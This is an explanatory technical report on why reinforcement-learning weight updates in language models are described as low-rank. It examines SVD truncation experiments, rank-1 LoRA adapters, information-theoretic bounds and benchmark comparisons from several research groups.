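# Low-rank structure of reinforcement-learning weight updates in language models

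## What it means for a weight update to be low-rank

A large language model computes with weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A model with eight billion parameters has a few hundred of these matrices, and they contain nearly all of its parameters. Fine-tuning trains a working model further, which changes the numbers in its matrices. For each matrix, the weight update, written ΔW, is the new matrix minus the old one. This report covers the weight updates that reinforcement learning produces, mostly in models being trained to solve math problems.

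Several research groups describe these updates as low-rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and even a large matrix can have very few. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, report that one direction per matrix recovers nearly all of the gain in reasoning. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a small add-on with one trainable direction per matrix learns as well as full training does. But Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, analyzed finished updates and found that their effective rank "remains substantial". These results can all be true because "low-rank" means something different in each.

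### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

In policy-gradient fine-tuning, the form of reinforcement learning discussed here, the model receives a question and writes several answers, picking each next token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to its own probabilities. A scorer grades the answers. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

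In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each answer by checking whether it is correct. This program replaces a reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR for a scheme that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for any other. Some developers also reward answers for following a required format, an option mentioned in *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on automatically generated training tasks.

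Raw scores make a poor training signal, since a correct answer to an easy question deserves less credit than a correct answer to a hard one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, handles this by comparing each answer with the other answers to the same question. If the rewards in the group are r₁, …, r_G, then answer i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

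Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven were right, each right answer would get an advantage of only about +0.38. When all eight are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO limits the credit from any one token by clipping the ratio between the token's new and old probabilities. It also adds a penalty when the model drifts far from a reference copy.

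RLVR refers to the source of the reward, while GRPO is a method for using the reward to update the model, so either can be used without the other. The original GRPO experiments in *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model. Thinking Machines rewarded answers by checking them, but used a simpler update rule that subtracts the group's mean reward without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

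Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual point of comparison. Here the model learns to imitate texts that somebody has supplied, such as worked solutions. *DeepSeekMath* puts both methods into one formula, in which the gradient (the direction of the step) is an average over tokens of

coefficient × ∇ log π(token | everything before it),

where π is the model's probability and ∇ denotes the derivative with respect to the weights. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the tokens come from the supplied texts. In GRPO the coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative, and the tokens come from the model itself. Training on the model's own current samples is called on-policy. SFT can push a model towards wording it would almost never have produced. GRPO can only adjust the odds among answers that the model already writes now and then.

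RLVR samples answers from the current model and pushes it away from the wrong ones, while SFT typically does neither. Comparing their updates therefore does not by itself show which of these two differences caused any contrast between them. A researcher can separate the two by varying one at a time. For example, *DeepSeekMath* describes an intermediate method that samples from the current model but trains only on the correct answers.

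### Splitting an update into directions

Let W be a weight matrix with m rows and n columns. It takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns Wx, a list of m numbers. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, so the layer returns Wx + ΔWx, and ΔWx is the entire effect of training on this layer.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of the simplest possible pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

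Each vᵢ is a list of n numbers with length 1, each uᵢ is a list of m numbers with length 1, and the singular value σᵢ is a positive number that sets the size of the piece. The pieces run from largest to smallest. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. Each pair of vectors is a singular direction of ΔW, and the number of pieces, r, is the rank. The first piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, is the rank-1 component. (The original matrix W has singular directions of its own, which are a separate matter and need not resemble those of ΔW.)

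A rank-1 change has an easy interpretation. Add σuvᵀ to W, and the layer's output becomes

Wx + σu(vᵀx).

The number vᵀx measures how strongly the input contains the pattern v. The layer then adds u, multiplied by this number and by σ, to its output. So v is the read vector and u is the write vector. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes an update with several directions as a superposition of operations, in which each v selects an input feature and each u sets the direction of the resulting output.

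If σ = 3 and v = (0.6, 0.8), then for the input (1, 2) the read vector v gives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and the update adds 3 × 2.2 = 6.6 times u to the layer's output. For the input (4, −3), it gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the output is the same as before training. For any input, the update can only move the output along one line, in the direction of u or opposite to it.

The decomposition does not show that each direction is a separate function the model has acquired. SVD makes its directions perpendicular by construction, so perpendicularity is no evidence that two of them have different functions. SVD also does not fix the signs of u and v, because reversing both leaves their product unchanged. Experiments are needed to determine whether a read vector corresponds to anything a person could describe.

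Two common measures compare the rank-1 component with the whole update, and they can differ a good deal. The norm share is the component's singular value divided by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. The energy share is the squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. For example, an update with one singular value of 3 and sixteen of 1 has rank 17 and a Frobenius norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. Its top direction has 3/5, or 60%, of the norm but only 9/25, or 36%, of the energy. Energy is the better measure of how much of an update one direction accounts for, because energy shares add up to 100% over all the directions and norm shares do not.

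Cai and colleagues report that the top direction has 19.3% of the update's norm after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and 7.7% after SFT. Squaring these figures gives energy shares of roughly 4% and 0.6%, provided the norm shares do not vary much from matrix to matrix. (They call their norm "L2", which for a matrix often means the largest singular value alone. The top direction would then always have 100% of the norm, so the figures make sense only as Frobenius norms.) A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent random numbers has about 0.1% of its energy in its top direction. The top direction after reinforcement learning therefore has a much larger share of the energy than it would in a random matrix, but it is still a small part of the update.

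### Low-rank adapters

The experiments so far take a finished update and look inside it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) imposes the structure before training starts. As *LoRA* (2021) proposed it, the method freezes the original weights and trains a product of two thin matrices that the layer adds to them:

W′ = W + γBA.

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank cannot exceed r. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) note in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that this reduces the number of trainable values from mn to (m + n)r. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with r = 1, the number falls from about 16.8 million to 8,192. Training usually begins with B at zero and A random, so the adapted model starts identical to the original.

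When r = 1, the two thin matrices are single vectors, b and a, and the adapter adds γbaᵀ, a rank-1 change with read vector a and write vector b. Dividing each vector by its length gives the singular vectors of the update. At higher ranks, training does not keep the columns of B or the rows of A orthogonal, so the singular vectors have to be computed from the product BA.

The size of a complete rank-1 adapter is the sum of the sizes of its updates to the individual weight matrices. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears repeatedly in this research, has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each. Four belong to attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and three to the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

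| Matrix | Input size | Output size | Rank-1 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One layer | | | 81,920 |

Over 32 layers, that comes to 2,621,440 parameters, or roughly one for every 3,000 in the model. A rank-1 adapter is therefore small relative to the model but still has millions of adjustable numbers. Thinking Machines round their own count to 3 million. Their figure of 0.70 billion for a rank-256 adapter works out to about 2.7 million per unit of rank, which fits if they also adapted the final matrix that turns the model's last internal state into a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary.

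### Four claims under one name

In the simplest sense, a weight update ΔW is low-rank if few of its singular values differ from zero. Updates almost never meet this definition exactly, because rounding and the randomness of training add small changes in every direction, so researchers count only the singular values that are clearly above zero. This count, called the numerical rank, can be computed from ΔW alone, without running the model on test questions. Ye and colleagues found one large singular value, a quick drop, and then a long tail that declines almost linearly and holds most of the energy. They think the tail is too regular to be random noise.

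A second claim is that a few directions of ΔW are enough to reproduce the trained model's performance. Researchers test this by adding only the top directions to the original model and evaluating it on a benchmark. The number of directions needed to match the trained model is called the functional rank, and it depends on the benchmark. For example, one direction might be enough to match performance on mathematics problems, while the rest of the update affects behavior that those problems don't test.

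The usual version of this test also amplifies the rank-1 component. Cai and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both scale it up until its norm matches that of the full update. When the top direction has 19.3% of the norm, the multiplier is a little over 5, so the tested model has moved about five times as far along that direction as training moved it. The test shows that the direction is useful, but it doesn't show that the other directions did nothing during training.

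LoRA experiments support a third claim, that training succeeds even when it is confined to a few directions. This means that some rank-1 change works and gradient steps can find it, but unrestricted training may find a different one. Ye and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters with GRPO and compared them with the rank-1 components of full updates trained on the same data. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for matrices that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed near zero across the layers, though the write vectors agreed somewhat better than the read vectors. If that result holds up, the success of rank-1 adapters does not confirm that full training works through its top direction.

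The fourth claim is about whether checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved at successive training steps, lie near a straight line. For each m-by-n weight matrix, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, flattened the change at each step into a row of mn numbers, stacked the rows, and applied SVD to the stack. The top direction of the stack is the trajectory direction, the main direction in which the matrix moves during training. They report that "RLVR updates are low-rank", but "rank-1" here describes the stack. The trajectory direction can have any rank when it is reshaped into an m-by-n matrix.

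A straight training path does not imply a low-rank ΔW, or vice versa. Suppose every training step adds the same small multiple of the identity matrix. The path is straight, so a single trajectory direction describes all of it, but ΔW has full rank and all its singular values are equal. If ΔW instead has rank 1 at every checkpoint but its read vector slowly turns, the path bends. A rank-1 adapter can behave this way because training can rotate both of its vectors.

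Weights can also move at a steady pace along one direction without following a straight path. Wei and colleagues measured how far each checkpoint had moved along the trajectory direction and fitted a straight line to that distance against the training step. The R² was above 0.98 for most matrices, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This shows a steady pace along the trajectory direction, but it does not measure how much the weights moved in other directions, and Wei and colleagues draw the path through the full weight space as a curve.

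Some of the claims support one another. If ΔW had only one non-zero singular value, one direction would reproduce the trained model exactly. The converse does not hold, so an update can have a functional rank of 1 and a high numerical rank. If one direction of a finished update is enough for the performance, then a good rank-1 change exists. This makes the success of rank-1 adapters less surprising but does not guarantee it.

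In all of these claims, "rank-1" means one direction per matrix. A model with 36 layers of seven matrices has 252 matrices, so a rank-1 update to it consists of 252 read vectors and 252 write vectors, which act one after another with other computation in between. They might all serve one purpose or many. The notation can also make the number of directions easy to misread. Cai and colleagues use "Rank-1" for a single direction and "Rank-1%" for the top 1% of directions, and their most prominent comparison of reduced models with fully trained ones uses "Rank-1%". In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, 1% is about 41 directions, which adds up to more than 10,000 over 252 matrices of that size.

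## Experiments that keep only the largest direction of a finished update

Cai and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether one direction per matrix can replace a whole update. They took models already trained with reinforcement learning, kept only the largest direction of each weight update, and measured how well the models still solved problems. The first version of their paper dates from October 2025. A longer version, published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, covers more models and training methods.

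### How the test works

The test needs two sets of weights: those of a base model, and those of the same model after reinforcement learning that was free to change every weight. For each matrix, the researchers compute ΔW and keep only its rank-1 component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. They then multiply it by a factor that makes it as large as the whole update,

α = ‖ΔW‖ / σ₁,

and add the enlarged component to the base matrix. The resulting rank-1 model differs from the base model by one read vector and one write vector per matrix, and it gets no further training before the test. In a variant, the researchers keep the top 1%, 10% or more of the directions.

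The first version covers five policy-gradient methods (PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO) that differ mainly in how they compute advantages and limit the size of each step. Cai and colleagues used RLOO, GRPO and DAPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers per problem, and training ended when the average reward had not improved for five steps in a row. They also downloaded three finished models: Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B for PPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero for Dr. GRPO, and the 32-billion-parameter DAPO-Qwen-32B for DAPO.

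The abstract lists eight models and seven algorithms. Those totals match the experiments only if they include two contrast cases, one model trained by SFT and one by distillation, which leaves six models and five algorithms as evidence about reinforcement learning. The introduction to the longer version raises the totals to 13 models and 10 algorithms, and the 10 again include methods other than policy-gradient training. The new models include a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, a GLM-4 and a Llama. The accuracy tables for these three show results for AlphaRL, a method for predicting later weights from early checkpoints, but not for keeping only the top direction of the finished update.

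Four of the six benchmarks test mathematics: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (500 competition problems), and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American contest. The other two are Minerva, which has quantitative science questions, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

### What one direction can do

On average, the rank-1 models kept 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. Cai and colleagues found that the rank-1 model could score higher than the fully trained model when the training algorithm was RLOO, GRPO or DAPO.

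They repeated the test at checkpoints throughout training. Early on, the rank-1 model scored slightly below the full model from the same step, but it later caught up. They hypothesize that gradients point in scattered directions early in training and gradually converge on one that improves reasoning.

Cai and colleagues also added other singular directions to the base model, one at a time. The top direction gave the highest accuracy, and accuracy fell for directions with smaller singular values. Several of the larger directions still improved reasoning substantially on their own. The researchers conclude that these directions, though perpendicular, have largely the same function as the first.

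Two directions that each raise the accuracy score by themselves may still do different things. For example, one might mainly make the model check its work, while the other mainly makes it state its final answer in the required form. One could test this by checking whether the two directions fix the same problems, or whether adding both helps more than enlarging either one.

The description of this experiment also doesn't specify whether the researchers rescaled the directions. If they enlarged each one to the norm of the full update, the decline in accuracy shows that the top direction is better regardless of size. If they left each direction at its original size, the smaller ones may have done worse only because they were smaller.

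### What the enlargement does

After DAPO, α is about 5.2, because the top direction has 19.3% of the norm. This assumes that Cai and colleagues' "L2 norm" is the Frobenius norm. Ye and colleagues, who later used the same procedure, write the Frobenius norm explicitly in their formula.

The enlarged component is as long as the full update but points in a very different direction. The cosine similarity between the two equals the top direction's share of the norm, 0.193, which is an angle of about 79 degrees. The distance from the rank-1 model to the fully trained model is therefore √(2 − 2 × 0.193), or about 1.27, times the norm of the update. This is farther than the base model, whose distance from the trained model is the norm itself. The rank-1 model nevertheless scores about as well as the trained model on these benchmarks.

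Cai and colleagues also scaled the component by a second factor, λ. The component has the norm of the full update at λ = 1 and its original size from training at λ ≈ 0.19. Accuracy rose quickly with λ, then leveled off, with a peak near λ = 0.7, or about 3.6 times the original size. Ye and colleagues comment that the rank-1 component would be too small to take effect without any scaling.

If the top direction had produced the whole gain in the trained model, it should have worked at its original size. It had to be enlarged, which suggests that the other directions supply much of the effect in the trained model, perhaps by pushing its behavior the same way. Several other directions also helped in the single-direction experiment, which fits this explanation. Another possibility is that training stopped early, so moving the full model farther along the top direction would have improved it too.

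Removing only the top direction from the trained model would help separate these accounts. If accuracy stayed high, that direction would be sufficient but not necessary for the gain.

### Ratios of accuracy and shares of the gain

According to the abstract, the top direction recovers "over 99% of performance gains", but the experiments measure relative accuracy, the rank-1 model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. This ratio credits the rank-1 model with accuracy the base model already had.

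Relative accuracy can be much higher than the share of the training gain that a reduced model recovers. Wei and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B-Base at 73.9% on the MATH benchmark before training and 88.5% after it, a gain of 14.6 points. A reduced model with a relative accuracy of 99% would score 87.6%, which is 13.7 points above the base model, or about 94% of the gain. A reduced model that recovered none of the gain would still have a relative accuracy of 83.5%.

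If R is the relative accuracy and b is the base model's accuracy divided by the trained model's, then

share of gain recovered = (R − b) / (1 − b).

Relative accuracy overstates how much of the training gain a reduced model recovers, and the overstatement is large when the base model is already good. On AIME 2025, Wei and colleagues measured a rise from 10.0% to 29.2%, so a relative accuracy of 99% would mean that the reduced model had recovered 98.5% of the gain. The difference is much larger on MATH. When Wei and colleagues ran AlphaRL there as a baseline on the same model, it reached 85.0%, which is 96% of the trained model's accuracy but only 76% of the gain.

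Converting the 99.17% average into a share of the gain would require the base accuracy for every model and benchmark, but the paper's accuracy tables begin at 5% of training. At that point, the DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base already averaged 35.45% over the six benchmarks, against 53.38% at the end, which is a relative accuracy of 66%. If that checkpoint stood in for the base model, a relative accuracy of 99.17% would correspond to nearly 98% of the gain after that point. With the MATH figures from Wei and colleagues, it would correspond to about 95%.

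So the top direction still appears to recover most of the gain, even if "over 99%" is too strong. Averaging the ratios can also hide a shortfall on one benchmark if the rank-1 model beats its fully trained counterpart on another.

A test on Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck, largely avoids the problem because the model started out so weak. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by self-play, in which one model plays both sides of the game, and measured how often it beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They also tested its mathematics during training.

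| Training completed | Poker wins, full model | Poker wins, rank-1 model | MATH-500, full model | MATH-500, rank-1 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 2% | 45% | 45% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 52% | 51% |
| 20% | 13% | 15% | 56% | 58% |
| 30% | 27% | 25% | 61% | 61% |
| 40% | 43% | 44% | 64% | 64% |
| 60% | 52% | 52% | 68% | 68% |
| 80% | 61% | 59% | 73% | 71% |
| 100% | 65% | 62% | 77% | 77% |

At the end of training, the rank-1 model won 62% of games and the full model won 65%, a ratio of 95%. The rank-1 model also recovered 95% of the gain over the earliest checkpoint, which won 3%. At every stage, the rank-1 models stayed within three points of the full models on both tests. These results are better evidence than the 99.17% average, because a rank-1 model that had learned nothing would have lost almost every game. They also show the effect when the reward is for winning a game instead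 of solving a mathematics problem. However, they come from only one training run, and the table has no error bars.

Wei and colleagues measured 64.0% on MATH for the same base model before any training, but in the poker run it scored only 45% on MATH-500 after the first 5% of training. The two groups must have tested the model differently, for instance with different prompts or answer formats. Part of the rise from 45% to 77% could therefore come from the model learning to present its answers better, and a direction that recovers the rise may partly be recovering that change in presentation.

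### Comparison with other training methods

The paper's introduction presents the rank-1 result as distinctive to reinforcement learning. The longer version compares DAPO with four other methods. SFT and offline distillation both train on supplied text, which in offline distillation comes from a stronger model. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the text and a teacher model guides it token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of supplied answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

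The table shows Cai and colleagues' results on MATH-500 when only the top direction is kept. The energy shares and enlargement factors are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's average norm shares.

| Method | Average norm of ΔW | Top direction's share of norm | Energy share | Enlargement (α) | Relative accuracy of rank-1 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 3.7% | 5.2 | 100.00% |
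| DPO | 0.79 | 11.42% | 1.3% | 8.8 | 62.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.45% | 1.1% | 9.6 | 56.40% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 13.0 | 2.50% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 7.9 | 1.50% |

The last column must be relative accuracy, because the fully trained DAPO model scores only 80.95% on MATH-500. DAPO's entry is exactly 100.00% in every variant of the test, from keeping one direction to keeping 90% of them. These entries may be rounded or capped, since the text reports that the rank-1 model can surpass the full model.

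Cai and colleagues interpret the table as showing that SFT and offline distillation spread their gains over many directions, while DAPO concentrates its gain in one. That explanation is not enough to account for the SFT result. No model can score above 100%, so a relative accuracy of 2.5% means an accuracy of at most 2.5%, and the base model was certainly far better than that. If the top SFT direction had merely lacked the useful changes, the rank-1 model would have scored about as well as the base model. Adding the enlarged direction must therefore have made the model worse.

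The size of the updates may be the reason. The average SFT update has about 1,000 times the norm of the average DAPO update, although the text, which predates the table, gives the gap as one to two orders of magnitude. The SFT run also used a learning rate ten times as high. Rescaling puts the full norm of the update into a single direction. For an input of length 1, a typical SFT update can change the layer's output by at most 0.077 × 10.75, or about 0.83, while the rescaled component can change it by as much as 10.75, always along the same line.

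The rescaling is fair for inputs that point in random directions, because it keeps the average squared change in the output the same. But training builds the read vectors from inputs that the layer received, so the layer's inputs on ordinary text probably align with them more strongly than random inputs would. Every layer would then add a large multiple of its own write vector at many positions in the text.

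DAPO's update can change the output by at most about 0.01 for an input of length 1. Even if the top direction were useless, a change this small would probably leave the base model working, so the rank-1 model would still earn the part of the score that the base model already gets. DAPO's lowest likely score in this test is therefore high, while SFT's score can fall almost to zero.

Across the methods, a larger average update always goes with a worse rank-1 model, which fits this explanation. The top direction's share of the norm predicts the results less well, since offline distillation has the second-highest share but the worst score. Five methods are too few to prove that update size is the cause, especially since they also differ in data, and offline distillation uses a different base model.

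The size of the update cannot explain every result, however. When Cai and colleagues kept 90% of the directions of the SFT update, relative accuracy was only 46.75%, and for offline distillation it was 23.25%. The removed tenth consists of the smallest directions, so it holds at most 10% of the energy, and rescaling would enlarge the remaining update by no more than about 5%. Either these models depend heavily on very small directions, as Cai and colleagues believe, or some other part of the procedure damages the models.

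One possible cause is the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. Cai and colleagues found that SFT and offline distillation shift the embeddings noticeably, while reinforcement learning hardly moves them. If the reduced models kept the base model's embeddings, or truncated the changes to them, their layers would receive different inputs from those they were trained on. Rebuilding the SFT model from all of its directions by the same procedure would test this. The rebuilt model should score exactly as well as the original. If it did not, the cause would be something other than the truncation.

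To test the effect of size, the researchers could add the top SFT direction at many different strengths, starting well below its original size. If accuracy returned to the base level at small strengths but never rose above it, the rescaling would explain the collapse, but the top SFT direction would still carry little of the gain. If accuracy rose well above the base level at some intermediate strength, SFT would have a useful top direction too, and the contrast with reinforcement learning would largely disappear. Adding a random rank-1 change of the same norm would show how much damage any change of that size does.

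The comparison also needs each model's accuracy before and after training, because relative accuracy doesn't show whether the complete update improved the model. If it didn't, there is no gain for the top direction to recover. Cai and colleagues write that SFT and distillation do not consistently improve reasoning, even with the complete update.

Base accuracy matters just as much for DPO and on-policy distillation, whose results look like partial successes. Their rank-1 models scored at most 62.25% and 56.40%, and would have scored about 50% and 45% if the fully trained models scored 80%. Both methods started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which Wei and colleagues measured at 73.9%. The base model probably scored lower in the tests by Cai and colleagues, whose RLOO run was at 57.25% after a tenth of its training. Still, these two rank-1 models may have recovered none of the gain from training, or done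 worse than the untrained model.

Cai and colleagues nonetheless take both methods as evidence that the low-rank pattern is "not unique to RL", which qualifies the claim in their introduction. They suggest that the pattern arises from training on the model's own samples and from limits on how far the model may drift. In their table, DPO has only the second property, while DAPO and on-policy distillation have both. Yet the rank-1 models from DAPO and on-policy distillation differ by more than 40 percentage points, so these two properties alone cannot explain the results.

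### Related tests by other groups

Ye and colleagues applied the same truncation and rescaling to several other trained models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained with DAPO. They started from the result on reasoning and looked at other abilities, most of which got worse. Their work is not fully independent, since Junfeng Fang is an author of both papers.

Wei and colleagues, a separate team, also report that a rank-1 reconstruction preserves nearly all of the gain on MATH. But they kept the direction of each matrix's trajectory during training, not the top singular direction of its finished update. Their experiment supports the idea that training moves the weights in a simple way, but it does not test whether one read vector and one write vector per matrix are enough. They also ran AlphaRL, which uses rank-1 components from early checkpoints to predict later weights, so that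 run does not test the finished update either.

A direct replication would need little computing power compared with training. The PPO, Dr. GRPO and 32-billion-parameter DAPO models that Cai and colleagues downloaded are public, as are their base models. Another group could decompose the same updates, test the top direction both at its original size and enlarged, and report the base model's accuracy alongside each result.

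## Experiments that train only a rank-1 adapter

Training sets the size of the change a rank-1 adapter makes, so the adapter doesn't need to be scaled up afterward, as the top direction of a finished update does. But an adapter can fail for reasons unrelated to its rank, such as a badly chosen learning rate, and the published results conflict.

### The Thinking Machines comparison

Thinking Machines published its comparison in September 2025, with John Schulman as the named author. The team trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on problems from GSM8K and MATH. They avoided Qwen models in this experiment because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its math performance, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A larger experiment did use Qwen3-8B-Base, training it on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 harder problems.

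The researchers repeated the training at many learning rates for each rank and for full fine-tuning, then compared the best results. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing them at a single shared rate would put one at a disadvantage.

At its best learning rate, the rank-1 adapter matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH, to within the noise of the runs. On DeepMath, the learning curves for different ranks and for full fine-tuning nearly coincided, and the models did similarly well on held-out AIME problems. With both methods, answers grew longer as the models learned to backtrack and check their work.

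These adapters covered every weight matrix. On MATH, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, and using both did about as well as using only the feed-forward ones.

### What the information argument bounds

Thinking Machines had expected rank 1 to be enough because policy-gradient training gives a model very little information. In SFT, every token of a supplied text can teach the model something, whereas in reinforcement learning an answer of several thousand tokens is only marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines cite earlier experiments in which language models stored about two bits per parameter, and at that rate the adapter could store about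 6 million bits.

They also apply the count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. At one bit per answer, the total is about 5.3 million bits, and they predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

The argument can be made exact. One sampled answer contributes the gradient G = S × Adv, where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and Adv is its advantage. Let R be the unknown reward function, the rule that decides which answers are right. Given the current weights, S depends only on which answer the model happened to write, so it reveals nothing about R. Then

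I(G; R) ≤ I(S, Adv; R) = I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another, and H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a quantity. Every term is conditional on the training so far. The first step holds because G is a function of S and Adv, and a calculation cannot add information. The equality holds because S alone provides no information about R. The last step holds because a quantity cannot provide more information than its entropy. If the advantage can take B different values, H(Adv) is at most log₂ B.

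A correct-or-incorrect verdict on an answer carries at most one bit of information. The average falls to about 0.29 bits when a model solves 5% of its problems, and to zero when it solves none, in which case the model learns nothing.

The bound applies to information about the reward and does not limit the rank of ΔW. S has an entry for every weight in the model and changes with the random wording of each answer. Full fine-tuning adds up hundreds of thousands of these gradients, and their sum can have a high numerical rank even if it contains few bits about which answers were right.

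The argument also gives no reason to prefer low rank over other ways of reducing the number of trainable parameters, because a single trainable number multiplying a fixed full-rank matrix can produce a full-rank change.

The argument also does not show that gradient steps will find a good solution. In one of Thinking Machines' SFT experiments, attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than feed-forward-only adapters of rank 128, even though both had about 0.25 billion parameters.

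### Replications

Hugging Face, which maintains the training library TRL, repeated the reinforcement-learning comparison on its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. Over 500 steps, the average training reward of a rank-1 adapter matched that of full fine-tuning. The learning rates were 10⁻⁵ for the adapter and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning, in line with the tenfold rule. The comparison did not include accuracy on new problems.

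mlsquare's code repository *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning with little training data. The best learning rate for LoRA was again about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning.

### Learning with 13 parameters

If rewards supply so little information, training may need far fewer than 3 million parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* with a method called TinyLoRA. An ordinary adapter must train at least one read vector and one write vector per matrix, whereas TinyLoRA takes both from the original weights and freezes them.

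For each matrix W, the method computes the two largest singular directions of W itself, which are principal directions of the pretrained weights. It then adds a change built from them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ.

U holds the two write vectors, V holds the two read vectors, and Σ holds their singular values. Each P is a fixed, random 2-by-2 matrix that mixes the two directions. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₖ, and several weight matrices can share them.

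Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 of these matrices, so one number per matrix makes 196 parameters. With 13 parameters, about 15 matrices share each number. In that case, the direction of each matrix's change is fixed before training, and training sets only the size and sign of the change. The model improves even though it learns no read or write vectors.

Morris and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K, trying seven learning rates at each adapter size. They report that accuracy rose from 76% before training to 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120. SFT did much worse at the same sizes, reaching 83% and 84%, and worked best with at least a million parameters.

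The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 answers and up to 90,000 bits of reward. The adapter could hold less than 1/400 of that, so the one-bit-per-answer bound can be very loose.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the gap with SFT arises because an SFT model must use capacity to learn every detail of the supplied answers, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem. In reinforcement learning, details unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many samples. But the models were also trained on different text, and SFT on the model's own correct answers would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

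The size of the GSM8K gain is also uncertain. The untrained model's score is 76% in the text but 88.2% in the results table, where the figure comes from another research group. In that table, the 13-parameter model scores 91.8% and the fully trained one 91.7%. The gain from training 13 parameters could therefore be 15 points or fewer than 4, depending on how the model was tested. If 88.2% is the right starting point for the SFT runs too, small-scale SFT made the model worse.

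The harder benchmarks are more informative. Morris and colleagues trained on difficult problems and tested on six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and MATH-500. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

| Trainable parameters | Average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
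| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

The scores in the first and last rows come from the other group, so differences in testing may distort the shares. Even so, a gain of nearly 10 points from training 13 numbers is hard to explain unless the model could already do most of what the problems require. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

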